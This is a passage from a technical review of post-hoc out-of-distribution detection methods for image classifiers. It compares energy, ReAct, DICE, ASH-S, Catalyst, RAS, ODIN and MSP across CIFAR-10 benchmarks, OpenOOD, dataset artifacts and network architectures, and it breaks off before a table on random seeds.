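Here Q is the sum of all the features before pruning and Q_p is the sum of those that remain after it. A related method, SCALE, applies the same factor to every feature and prunes none. ASH needs no statistics from the training images, but the user still has to choose the percentile.

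### From DenseNet to ResNet-18

Hassan and colleagues tested these methods on a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10, using the six OOD sets from the 2020 energy comparison. They chose each method's settings by its published procedure. The last column of the table gives OpenOOD's averages for ResNet-18, as listed by Guglielmo and Masana. It shows only AUROC because OpenOOD's FPR95 uses the reversed definition. All values are percentages.

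| Score | DenseNet-101, FPR95 | ResNet-18, FPR95 | DenseNet-101, AUROC | ResNet-18, AUROC | OpenOOD's ResNet-18, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 22.4 | 35.5 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 |
| ReAct | 17.1 | 29.8 | 96.6 | 95.2 | 89.3 |
| DICE | 14.5 | 31.0 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 82.3 |
| ASH-S | 11.7 | 21.0 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 82.9 |
| KNN | 13.1 | 31.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 92.2 |

In Hassan and colleagues' tests, DICE cut energy's FPR95 by 35% on the DenseNet but by only 13% on the ResNet-18. ASH-S cut it by 48% and 41%, respectively. In OpenOOD, both methods made detection worse, lowering energy's AUROC by more than 7 points. ReAct lowered it by less than 1 point.

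Nothing specific to DenseNet can explain this reversal, because the same methods helped with one set of ResNet-18 weights and hurt with another. The two architectures also don't differ much in their number of features, with 342 in the DenseNet and 512 in ResNet-18. Each DenseNet class may still rely on fewer features, which would leave DICE more useless weights to remove and explain its larger benefit there. Neither Hassan and colleagues nor Guglielmo and Masana measured this.

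Part of the reversal comes from the choice of images. OpenOOD includes near-OOD sets such as CIFAR-100, on which DICE and ASH-S also did worse than energy in Hassan and colleagues' ResNet-18 test, with AUROCs of 89.1% and 87.6% compared with 90.1%. But the choice of images can't explain all of it, because ASH-S also did worse in OpenOOD on the three sets that both benchmarks share, SVHN, Textures and Places365. It averaged 82.6% on them in OpenOOD, while Hassan and colleagues' average of 95.95% over six sets implies at least 91.9% on the same three, even if ASH-S scored 100% on the others. The remaining difference must come from the trained weights, the chosen percentile or details of image preparation. A lack of tuning data doesn't explain it, since OpenOOD tunes its methods on held-out OOD images.

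Guglielmo and Masana trace the problem to the rescaling step. In OpenOOD, pruning without rescaling (ASH-P) had an AUROC of 89.5%, close to energy's 90.0%, while rescaling without pruning (SCALE) had 85.2%. They also found that the largest features of OOD images were smaller than those of CIFAR-10 images, but the low-ranked features were larger. This flatter profile makes Q/Q_p larger, so ASH-S enlarges the features of OOD images more than those of CIFAR-10 images.

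This can reverse a ranking. For example, if a familiar picture has features (9, 1, 0, 0) and an OOD picture has features (4, 2, 1, 1), the familiar picture's top feature is initially more than twice as large. When only the largest feature of each is kept, the familiar picture has a Q/Q_p of 10/9 and a factor of 3.04, so its top feature becomes 27.3. The OOD picture has a Q/Q_p of 8/4 and a factor of 7.39, so its top feature becomes 29.6.

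This explanation is incomplete. The condition under which SCALE's theory predicts a benefit failed in three of the four OpenOOD settings that Guglielmo and Masana examined, yet ASH-S lowered AUROC only on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.4 to 5.7 points in the other three settings. The shape of the profile may indicate a risk, but an operator can't tell from it whether ASH-S will help on a particular network.

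In the observed profile, OOD images did not have unusually large top features on average, which also goes against the reasoning behind ReAct. Clipping could still help with individual images that do. DICE and ASH-S gave very different results on two sets of ResNet-18 weights, which is a reason to test any edit on the network at hand. KNN, by contrast, beat energy in all three columns of AUROC results.

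### Catalyst: statistics from before the pooling layer

Pooling summarizes each channel in the feature vector by its average. In a channel with 16 positions, one response of 8 and fifteen zeros average 0.5, as do sixteen responses of 0.5. The maximum distinguishes the two cases, since it is 8 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

Hassan and colleagues' method, Catalyst, uses such statistics to adjust an existing score:

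1. For each channel, compute the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum over its positions.
2. Limit each value to a ceiling c, as ReAct does, and add up the results over all channels. The sum is a factor γ.
3. Multiply the score by γ. For KNN, divide the distance by γ instead.

The value of c was chosen without OOD images, using in-distribution images with added noise. With the maximum as the statistic, Catalyst lowered energy's FPR95 on ResNet-18 from 35.50% to 16.59%, and adding ReAct lowered it further to 13.19%. On DenseNet-101, the corresponding figures were 22.41%, 10.71% and 8.42%. Catalyst also lowered KNN's FPR95 on ResNet-18 from 31.02% to 15.62%. The abstract's 32.87% reduction on CIFAR-10 is the relative drop from 19.65%, the FPR95 of ReAct and DICE combined, to 13.19%.

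Hassan and colleagues attribute the improvement to information that pooling discards, but their results suggest that this is only part of the reason. When the statistic is the mean, γ is the sum of the clipped features, which remain available after pooling. This version lowered FPR95 to 24.85% on ResNet-18 and 13.73% on DenseNet-101, achieving 56% and 74% of the improvement obtained with the maximum. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to the overall size of the features, although the maximum adds to it, especially on ResNet-18.

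Their theoretical argument also doesn't establish that multiplying by γ improves detection. They prove that it widens the gap between the average scores of familiar and OOD images if γ is at least as large on average for familiar images as for OOD ones, averages at least 1 and is uncorrelated with the score. A constant factor of 2 meets these conditions and doubles the gap, but it leaves the order of the images unchanged, so neither AUROC nor FPR95 would improve.

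Near-OOD images remain difficult to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, Catalyst lowered the energy score's FPR95 on ResNet-18 only from 52.32% to 50.98% and raised its AUROC by 0.2 points. When Catalyst used the mean as its statistic, MSP's AUROC fell from 88.2% to 71.9%. Hassan and colleagues suggest that the features of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are too similar for γ to differ much.

The Catalyst paper does not test its method on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark. It criticizes OpenOOD for leaving out some difficult image sets and for tuning methods on OOD images. DICE and ASH-S did much worse on OpenOOD than in their own tests, so Catalyst's large far-OOD gains may not carry over either. The paper also claims that Catalyst reduces FPR95 by a third compared with a method from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, but it compares its own average with results from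 OpenOOD. These figures cover different image sets and probably use different definitions of FPR95.

### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), has no setting to tune. It first sorts the features of each familiar image by size and averages the sorted lists position by position to get a reference profile. For a new image, RAS replaces the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on. If the profile is (4, 1, 0.2), the features (3, 0, 1) become (4, 0.2, 1). The last layer then computes new logits from these features, and the energy score is computed from those logits.

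After this step, every picture has the same set of feature values, so the feature vectors all have the same length and differ only in the order of the features. Like KNN's normalization, RAS discards the information in the vector's length, but it also discards the relative sizes of the features.

Building the profile takes a small number of unlabeled familiar images, which need not come from the training set. In a test on ResNet-18, RAS took 6% longer to run than the energy score. Using the altered features for classification as well lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.06% to 95.03%.

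On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks, RAS did much better than ASH-S and DICE but barely raised the average AUROC of plain energy, from 90.0% to 90.2%, a difference well within the variation between the three trained networks. It improved energy's FPR95, by OpenOOD's definition, from 48.2% to 40.2%, which was still worse than plain MSP's 37.2% and KNN's 27.5%. RAS looks strongest in Guglielmo and Masana's main comparison because that table includes only energy and methods that edit features or weights; the MSP and KNN results are in their appendix.

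RAS has a small average gain on CIFAR-10 because it improves detection on some OOD sets and worsens it on others. In an ablation, AUROC rose by 2.7 points on Textures and 2.4 on Places365 but fell by 3.0 on SVHN and 2.0 on digits. On CIFAR-10, the top features are smaller for OOD images than for familiar ones, so replacing these features with typical values raises the average energy score of OOD images from 5.96 to 6.66. The average for familiar images falls from 9.09 to 8.67. This narrows the gap between the groups, and RAS avoids an average loss only because the scores within each group also move closer together.

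Guglielmo and Masana then applied the shift in one direction at a time. On CIFAR-10, only lowering the features that exceeded the reference improved average AUROC by 1.5 points. Only raising the low ones improved it by 0.1 points, and the full method, which does both, improved it by 0.2. They present the two directions as complementary, which fits their ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 raising the low features cancels most of the benefit of lowering the high ones.

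RAS is more useful on CIFAR-10 when combined with scores that measure distance. ViM subtracts a penalty from the energy score for features outside the subspace that familiar images mostly occupy. Adding RAS raised ViM's average AUROC from 91.9% to 93.1%, above KNN's 92.2%. In a separate test on another ResNet-18, scaling the feature vectors to a common length lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 69.5% to 46.2%, and RAS lowered it to 41.0%.

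## The held-out image sets and the OpenOOD re-test

DICE and ASH-S beat the energy score on one group of OOD images and lost to it on another, although both tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN's results on a single DenseNet varied just as much, even between two collections of scene images. Much of this variation comes from how experimenters chose and prepared the images. In 2023, OpenOOD v1.5 dropped the sets on which ODIN had done best and retested the scores on CIFAR-10. ODIN did worse than MSP, and the energy score roughly matched MSP in AUROC.

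### Where the OOD images come from

Networks for CIFAR-10 take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so experimenters have to cut or shrink anything larger.

| OOD set | Content | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | objects in 200 classes | random patch of each picture |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | the same objects | whole picture, reduced |
| LSUN, cropped | scenes in 10 categories | random patch of each picture |
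| LSUN, shrunk | the same scenes | whole picture, reduced |
| iSUN | scenes, a subset of the SUN photographs | whole picture, reduced |
| SVHN | house numbers | already the right size |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | reduced |
| Places365 | scenes | reduced |
| MNIST | handwritten digits in gray | enlarged from 28 by 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | objects in 100 classes | already the right size |
| Noise | random color values, uniform or Gaussian | generated at the right size |

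Liang and colleagues prepared the TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN sets for their ODIN paper. According to *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), Liang's group took 10,000 test images each from TinyImageNet and LSUN and made a cropped and a shrunken version of each set. A TinyImageNet image is 64 by 64 pixels, so a crop covers a quarter of it and may miss the object. LSUN photographs are larger, so a crop may show only a piece of wall or sky.

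CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in little besides its classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that both are subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't separate them by photographic style.

### Traces of resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing procedure. Such noise often arises when resizing keeps scattered single pixels instead of averaging neighboring ones. A detector can then recognize the images by this noise rather than by their content.

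To test this, Tack and colleagues measured roughness with the total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels:

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbors}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

A row of four gray values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 has a total variation of 0.03, while the same values in the order 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 have a total variation of 0.14. The test flags a picture as OOD if its total variation is far from the average of the training images, and it uses no classifier. It still detected the shrunken sets well. On house numbers, which were not badly resized, its AUROC was 85.9%, close to the 88.6% that Tack and colleagues measured for MSP on a ResNet-18. House numbers probably stand out because their plain backgrounds make them smoother than most photographs.

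They then built two corrected sets with a standard resizing function. One has 1,000 images from each of ten LSUN categories, and the other has 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The roughness test no longer detected these images. The table gives AUROC in percent on the original and then the corrected set, always for a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Method | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
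| MSP | 90.7 → 87.5 | 88.3 → 87.4 |
| CSI, with class labels | 96.3 → 92.1 | 96.2 → 92.4 |
| CSI, without labels | 97.5 → 90.3 | 97.6 → 93.3 |
| Rotation prediction, without labels | 89.2 → 77.7 | 90.5 → 83.2 |

CSI, their own method, trains a network to tell each picture apart from other pictures and from rotated copies of itself. Rotation prediction trains a network to recognize how far a picture is rotated. MSP lost 3.2 and 0.9 points on the corrected sets, while rotation prediction lost 11.5 and 7.3, so the faulty sets can change how methods compare. On the ImageNet pictures, CSI's lead over MSP shrank from 7.9 points to 5.0.

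The corrected sets also contain different photographs from the originals, so resizing may not account for the whole change. Tack and colleagues tested neither ODIN nor the energy score, so their results don't show how much the traces had helped either one. ODIN may have gained more than MSP, since Hsu and colleagues found it very sensitive to style when they tested it on line drawings. But traces of shrinking can't explain the good results on cropped LSUN, because its images were not shrunk. Energy had its lowest FPR95 in the 2020 comparison on that set, where the detectors may have responded to the unusual scale of the patches.

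*Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports the same artifacts, but Zhang and colleagues note that the PyTorch-OOD library still included both sets of shrunken images in May 2023.

### Familiar classes among the OOD images

Some of TinyImageNet's 200 classes are animals or vehicles that CIFAR-10 also covers. When Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD, they removed 1,207 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet test images because those images belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. They also removed 1,305 of about 36,500 Places365 images (3.6%).

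The 12% overlap sets a minimum FPR95 for a correct detector. If the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images and treats these 1,207 pictures the same way, it accepts about 1,147 of them, so its FPR95 is 11.5% even if it rejects every other picture. On the DenseNet, ODIN reached 7.5% on shrunken TinyImageNet, which is below this minimum. If the version Liang and colleagues used had the same overlap, ODIN must have rejected at least 38% of the pictures that show a CIFAR-10 class, compared with 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Those rejections would be mistakes under the class-based definition of OOD, but they counted as successes in the 2018 test. They would be expected if ODIN responds partly to how the pictures were processed.

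STL-10, which some experiments have used as an OOD set, overlaps even more, sharing nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Tajwar and colleagues left that pair out of their tests for this reason but kept TinyImageNet, because earlier papers had used it and they considered its overlap small.

### Testing on a third dataset

The older experiments also tuned detectors on images from the test collections, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN. Shafaei and colleagues measured how misleading this can be using OD-test, which involves three datasets. They chose each detector's settings and threshold on one outlier dataset, then measured its accuracy on a different one, mixed with an equal number of familiar test images. They repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets, running 308 experiments per method. As an extreme case, they trained a network directly to separate familiar images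 from one outlier set. The network learned what distinguished those two datasets, so its accuracy was nearly perfect on them but averaged only 68% when the outliers came from a third, where guessing would give 50%.

Methods with more freedom to adapt to the outliers lost more accuracy in this way. ODIN, which has only a temperature, a perturbation size and a threshold to choose, did best on the larger and more varied images, but every method averaged below 80% accuracy on them. Accuracy is a stricter measure than AUROC because it falls when a threshold suits one outlier set but not the next, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold.

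Shafaei and colleagues ran each score on VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, and on ResNet-50. MSP and ODIN both did better on average with VGG-16, although ResNet-50 was the better classifier. ODIN was less sensitive than MSP to the choice of network.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the familiar data. They used a ResNet-34 and averaged three runs. Without OOD images for tuning, they set ODIN to T = 1000 and ε = 0, which is temperature scaling alone, and computed the Mahalanobis distance only near the end of the network.

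ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. When they trained on only a tenth of the familiar images, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 pairs and MSP beat it on 9. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a small training set gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix. They conclude that no method is better in general, though ODIN's record against MSP was fairly consistent. Both of its losses with the full training data came when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset:

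| OOD set, CIFAR-10 familiar | MSP, AUROC | ODIN, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | MSP, reversed FPR95 | ODIN, reversed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 90.0 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 53.8 | 63.1 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 21.3 | 23.7 |

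ODIN did worse than MSP on four of the five sets when measured by the reversed FPR95, which counts the familiar images a detector rejects. Those four include the two sets of shrunken images, where ODIN had a better AUROC than MSP.

Tuning ODIN on the OOD set itself raised its AUROC by less than half a point on four of these sets and by 4.9 points on faces. The gain was much larger with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the OOD images, where tuning raised AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2%.

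Two toy examples show why neither confidence nor distance always detects OOD points better. Each has two familiar classes of points in a plane that a straight line separates perfectly. In the first example, the classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The dividing line passes near (−6, −6), so the OOD points are about three times as far from it as the familiar points. Confidence grows with that distance, so MSP gives every OOD point a higher score than every familiar point, and its AUROC is 0%. The distance to the nearest training point separates the OOD points from the familiar ones perfectly.

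In the second example, the OOD points lie around (0, 0), close to the dividing line, and MSP reaches an AUROC of 100%. Most familiar points lie on two wide rings, but one class also has six points near (−0.8, −0.8), about 1.1 units from the center of the OOD cluster. Neighbors on that class's ring are 1.7 units apart, so a familiar test point can be farther from its nearest training point than an OOD point. The nearest-point distance has an AUROC of only 32.5%. Averaging the distances to all training points in each class and taking the smaller average raises the AUROC to 100%.

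### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times, each for 100 epochs, and computed every post-hoc score on all three networks. The networks' mean classification accuracy was 95.06%. The first OpenOOD had used one training run.

The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets from 2018 because they contain artifacts, and prepare a new version of TinyImageNet. They remove 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the in-distribution classes.

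The OpenOOD re-test tunes each method on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear among the OOD test images. Each method keeps the setting with the best AUROC on these validation images and uses it for all six test sets. This is stricter than tuning on each test set separately, but the settings are still partly fitted to the style of TinyImageNet, which also supplies one of the test sets.

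### ODIN and energy against the baseline

The ± values are standard deviations over the three training runs, and all figures are percentages:

| Score | Near-OOD, AUROC | Far-OOD, AUROC | Near-OOD, reversed FPR95 | Far-OOD, reversed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 48.17 ± 3.92 | 31.72 ± 1.84 |
| ODIN | 82.87 ± 1.85 | 87.96 ± 0.61 | 76.19 ± 6.08 | 57.62 ± 4.24 |
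| Maximum logit | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 91.10 ± 0.89 | 61.32 ± 4.62 | 41.68 ± 5.27 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 61.34 ± 4.63 | 41.69 ± 5.32 |

The FPR95 values are from the supplement to *RankOOD* (2026). *RankOOD* proposes a way to train classifiers for OOD detection. The supplement's AUROCs for these scores are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so the FPR95 values almost certainly come from the same OpenOOD runs, with OOD images as the positive class.

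ODIN no longer beats MSP on CIFAR-10 and is worse on both near-OOD and far-OOD images by both measures. Energy has no clear advantage over MSP either. Its AUROC is half a point higher on far-OOD images and half a point lower on near-OOD images, and to catch 95% of the OOD images it must reject 10 to 13 percentage points more of the familiar ones. The maximum logit and energy give almost identical results throughout, as expected from the analysis of the logits.

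| OOD set | MSP, AUROC | ODIN, AUROC | Energy, AUROC | MSP, reversed FPR95 | ODIN, reversed FPR95 | Energy, reversed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 82.2 | 86.4 | 53.1 | 77.0 | 66.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 43.3 | 75.4 | 56.1 |
| MNIST | 92.6 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| SVHN | 91.5 | 84.6 | 91.8 | 25.8 | 68.6 | 35.1 |
| Textures | 89.9 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 35.0 | 67.7 | 51.8 |
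| Places365 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 42.5 | 70.4 | 54.9 |

Energy's small lead over MSP on far-OOD images comes almost entirely from the handwritten digits in MNIST. Without MNIST, energy's average AUROC is 90.2% and MSP's is 90.1%. MNIST is also the only image set on which ODIN has a higher AUROC than MSP.

The logit-based scores do better when the classifier has more classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, far-OOD AUROC was 77.8% for MSP, 79.3% for ODIN and 79.8% for energy. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, it was 85.2% for MSP and 89.5% for both ODIN and energy. MSP was slightly ahead on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

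### Why the order changed

The change of network alone does not explain the reversal. Hassan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, the architecture OpenOOD used, on CIFAR-10. On the six OOD sets from the 2020 energy comparison, ODIN and energy both clearly beat MSP. AUROC was 91.3% with MSP, 95.2% with ODIN and 94.2% with energy. FPR95, with in-distribution images as positives, was 58.3% with MSP, 29.0% with ODIN and 35.5% with energy.

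The image sets explain much more. Three of the six sets in the energy comparison were cropped LSUN, shrunken LSUN and iSUN, all prepared by Liang and colleagues. OpenOOD dropped these and kept the other three: SVHN, Textures and Places365. The next table splits the published results in the same way. Each value is the average AUROC of ODIN or energy minus that of MSP, in points:

| Experiment | ODIN, LSUN and iSUN sets | ODIN, the three retained sets | Energy, LSUN and iSUN sets | Energy, the three retained sets |
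|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, wide residual network | +2.8 | −2.4 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| *DICE*, DenseNet | +4.1 | −1.6 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | +0.6 | −3.0 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| OpenOOD v1.5, ResNet-18 | – | −4.6 | – | +0.1 |

ODIN scored higher than MSP on the LSUN and iSUN sets in all three experiments that included them, and lower on the retained sets in all four. This includes the DenseNet, on which ODIN had its greatest success. Measured by AUROC, the reversal was therefore already present in the older results, but averaging over all six sets hid it. The energy score follows the same pattern more weakly, with differences close to zero on the retained sets.

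On the retained sets, Liu and colleagues' energy score had a better FPR95 than MSP (42.8% compared with 55.8%), but in OpenOOD it is far worse than MSP. The definition of FPR95 probably explains much of the change. The reversed version requires a detector to reject nearly all OOD images, so it penalizes a score that gives some of them very high values.

The earlier bell-curve example of a narrow and a wide score shows how large the effect can be. Under the older definition, FPR95 was 58% for the narrow score and 52% for the wide one. Under the reversed definition, the same curves give 36% and 58%, so the wide score goes from 6 points better than the narrow one to 22 points worse.

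OpenOOD's results fit this explanation. On SVHN and Places365, the energy score has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP, but its FPR95 is 9 to 12 points worse. Tajwar and colleagues' ResNet-34 had the same combination on the shrunken sets when they used temperature scaling alone.

ODIN's AUROC is 4.6 points lower than the maximum logit's on near-OOD images and 3.1 points lower on far-OOD ones. The perturbation is the likely cause, because with T = 1000 and no perturbation the two scores should rank images almost identically. Neither the images nor the metric explains the gap. A search that included ε = 0 should have found a setting about as good as the maximum logit, especially for TinyImageNet, which also supplied the validation images. But on TinyImageNet, ODIN's AUROC is 83.6% and the maximum logit's is 88.7%, so the search probably didn't include ε = 0. If so, OpenOOD's result is evidence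 against ODIN with a perturbation that doesn't suit the network, and weaker evidence about temperature scaling.

OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark includes no DenseNet or wide residual network, so it can't confirm or refute ODIN's much larger gain on the DenseNet in 2018. The benchmark also leaves out the images on which that gain was largest.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

The scores' rankings have changed little since *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) put the OpenOOD leaderboard online. *RankOOD* lists 22 post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10. By near-OOD AUROC, MSP is sixth, energy eighth, the maximum logit ninth and ODIN thirteenth. By far-OOD AUROC, energy is sixth, the maximum logit seventh, MSP ninth and ODIN thirteenth. Scores that use the feature vector, such as KNN, lead both lists. GEN, a form of entropy of the class probabilities, is the best score on near-OOD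 images among those computed from the outputs alone. Its AUROCs of 88.2% (near-OOD) and 91.4% (far-OOD) are only slightly above those of MSP and energy.

Many of these recent comparisons repeat the same measurements. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its comparison figures from the leaderboard and from the methods' own papers. *TriScore* reports somewhat different numbers for a ResNet-18, though these may still come from one of OpenOOD's three networks. On its four far-OOD sets, AUROC averages 91.0% for MSP, 91.7% for energy and 87.2% for ODIN. On TinyImageNet, MSP scores 0.3 points higher than energy and 7.7 points higher than ODIN.

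The six test sets remain standard. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Guglielmo and Masana, and *Perturb and Correct* (2026) all use them for CIFAR-10. *Perturb and Correct* builds an ensemble from an already trained network in at most about 100 seconds. On a variant of ResNet-18, it reached an AUROC of 91.6% on near-OOD images and 95.1% on far-OOD images, averaged over three networks. These figures are 3.5 and 4.4 points above OpenOOD's for MSP, a larger improvement than either ODIN or energy achieves in OpenOOD's results.

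## What happens to the scores when the network or its training changes

Evidence on whether ODIN works better on a DenseNet than on a wide residual network has to come from outside OpenOOD. Several papers test the same scores on more than one architecture, and a few researchers have changed one part of the network or its training at a time. Some scores vary so much between training runs that comparing two networks, each trained once, provides little evidence about the effect of architecture.

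### DenseNet-101 and ResNet-18

Sun and colleagues tested MSP, ODIN and energy on a DenseNet-101 as well as on the ResNet-18 from their nearest-neighbor experiments. Their five OOD sets have the same names as five of the six in the 2020 energy comparison. Leaving shrunken LSUN out of the 2020 averages therefore allows a rough comparison of FPR95:

| Network | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
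| DenseNet-101, 2022 | 49.95% | 30.02% | 30.16% |
| ResNet-18, 2022 | 57.67% | 38.43% | 38.02% |
| Wide residual network, 2020 | 50.82% | 37.53% | 34.09% |

The DenseNet and the wide network are within a point of each other with MSP, but the DenseNet is 4 points better with energy and 7.5 points better with ODIN. These gaps don't isolate the effect of architecture, because different groups trained the networks, sampled the images and chose ODIN's settings. The DenseNet row also isn't fully independent of earlier results. The *DICE* DenseNet averages 50.1% with MSP and 28.9% with ODIN on the same five sets, and Yixuan Li co-wrote both papers, so the two networks may share weights.

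The two networks from 2022 make a better comparison. The DenseNet's FPR95 is lower than the ResNet-18's by 7.7 points with MSP, 8.4 with ODIN and 7.9 with energy, so ODIN and energy each improve on MSP by almost the same amount on both networks. In 2018, by contrast, the DenseNet and WRN-28-10 were nearly equal with MSP but 16 points apart with ODIN.

Energy improves on MSP's AUROC by 2.2 points on the ResNet-18 (from 90.86% to 93.05%) but by only 0.4 on the DenseNet (from 92.05% to 92.44%), where ODIN reaches 93.86%. On the ResNet-18, ODIN and energy differ by less than 1 point of FPR95 and at most 0.12 points of AUROC on every set, which is expected if ODIN uses only temperature scaling. They differ more on the DenseNet, where ODIN's FPR95 is 55.96% and energy's is 68.03% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. ODIN probably changed the pixels on the DenseNet and hardly at all on the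 ResNet-18. If so, its results on the two networks come from different methods.

### Wide residual networks under a shared recipe

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* trained a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule. Each network trained for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by 10 twice. The OOD datasets were SVHN, TinyImageNet, resized LSUN and Textures.

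| Score | ResNet-18, FPR95 | WRN-28-10, FPR95 | ResNet-18, AUROC | WRN-28-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.10% | 51.96% | 91.39% | 91.00% |
| ODIN | 32.99% | 36.89% | 93.50% | 89.45% |
| Energy | 37.01% | 40.95% | 93.53% | 91.15% |

FPR95 is 5 points lower on the WRN-28-10 than on the ResNet-18 with MSP, but 4 points higher with ODIN and the energy score. Compared with MSP, ODIN lowers FPR95 by 24 points on the ResNet-18 and by 15 on the WRN-28-10, where it also lowers AUROC. Most of that drop in AUROC comes from textures, where it falls from 88.90% with MSP to 80.18% with ODIN. The 2018 results also show a smaller benefit from ODIN on the wide network, and here the training schedule can't be the reason. But the comparison has only one network of each kind, and both join their layers by addition, so it can't show the effect of DenseNet's stacking.

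The same paper includes a DenseNet in its ImageNet tests, which use networks that PyTorch distributes ready-trained. The OOD sets contain plants and animals, two kinds of scene, and textures:

| Network trained on ImageNet | MSP, FPR95 | ODIN, FPR95 | Energy, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.18% | 56.15% | 58.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.96% | 51.32% | 50.85% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 74.84% | 57.78% | 60.00% |

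ODIN helps the DenseNet about twice as much as it helps the ResNet-50, and the energy score helps it about three times as much. Both help MobileNet-V2 even more, ODIN by 17 points and energy by 15, but MobileNet-V2 also had the most room for improvement. MobileNet-V2 is a small network for phones that adds its shortcuts, as a residual network does, instead of stacking channels like a DenseNet, so a large benefit doesn't require stacked channels.

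The pytorch-ood library's page *CIFAR 10* gives averages over nine OOD sets for wide networks. AUROC is 91.4% with MSP, 92.1% with ODIN at ε = 0.002 and 93.1% with energy. FPR95, apparently in the reversed definition, is 29.9%, 34.4% and 31.1% respectively, so MSP does best on it. Four of the nine sets are the old cropped and shrunken ones.

These figures are probably not a new test of wide networks, because the library seems to distribute the same network that Liu and colleagues used in the energy paper. The library reproduces part of Yang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark with the same weights, using only MSP. AUROC there is 88.51% on textures and 88.24% on Places365, close to the 88.50% and 88.20% that Liu and colleagues reported in 2020. MSP's AUROC on this network is within 2 points of the OpenOOD ResNet-18 figure on all five sets that the two tests share, so the change of architecture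 makes little difference, at least for the baseline.

### Three versions of ResNet and ten seeds

In 2023, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, changed one part of the experiment at a time and kept the rest fixed. They first trained three public versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the familiar test images was similar, but AUROC on house numbers was not:

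| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| MSP | 89.4% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| Maximum logit | 89.0% | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| Energy | 89.0% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| KNN | 92.5% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 90.1% | 89.7% |

Szyc and colleagues present these as small implementation differences hidden by the name "ResNet", but they may be larger than that. ResNet-101 usually ends in 2,048 features and ResNet-110 in only 64. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, results for the maximum logit varied much less, from 84.1% to 88.2%.

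They then trained one ResNet ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the range as the best run minus the worst:

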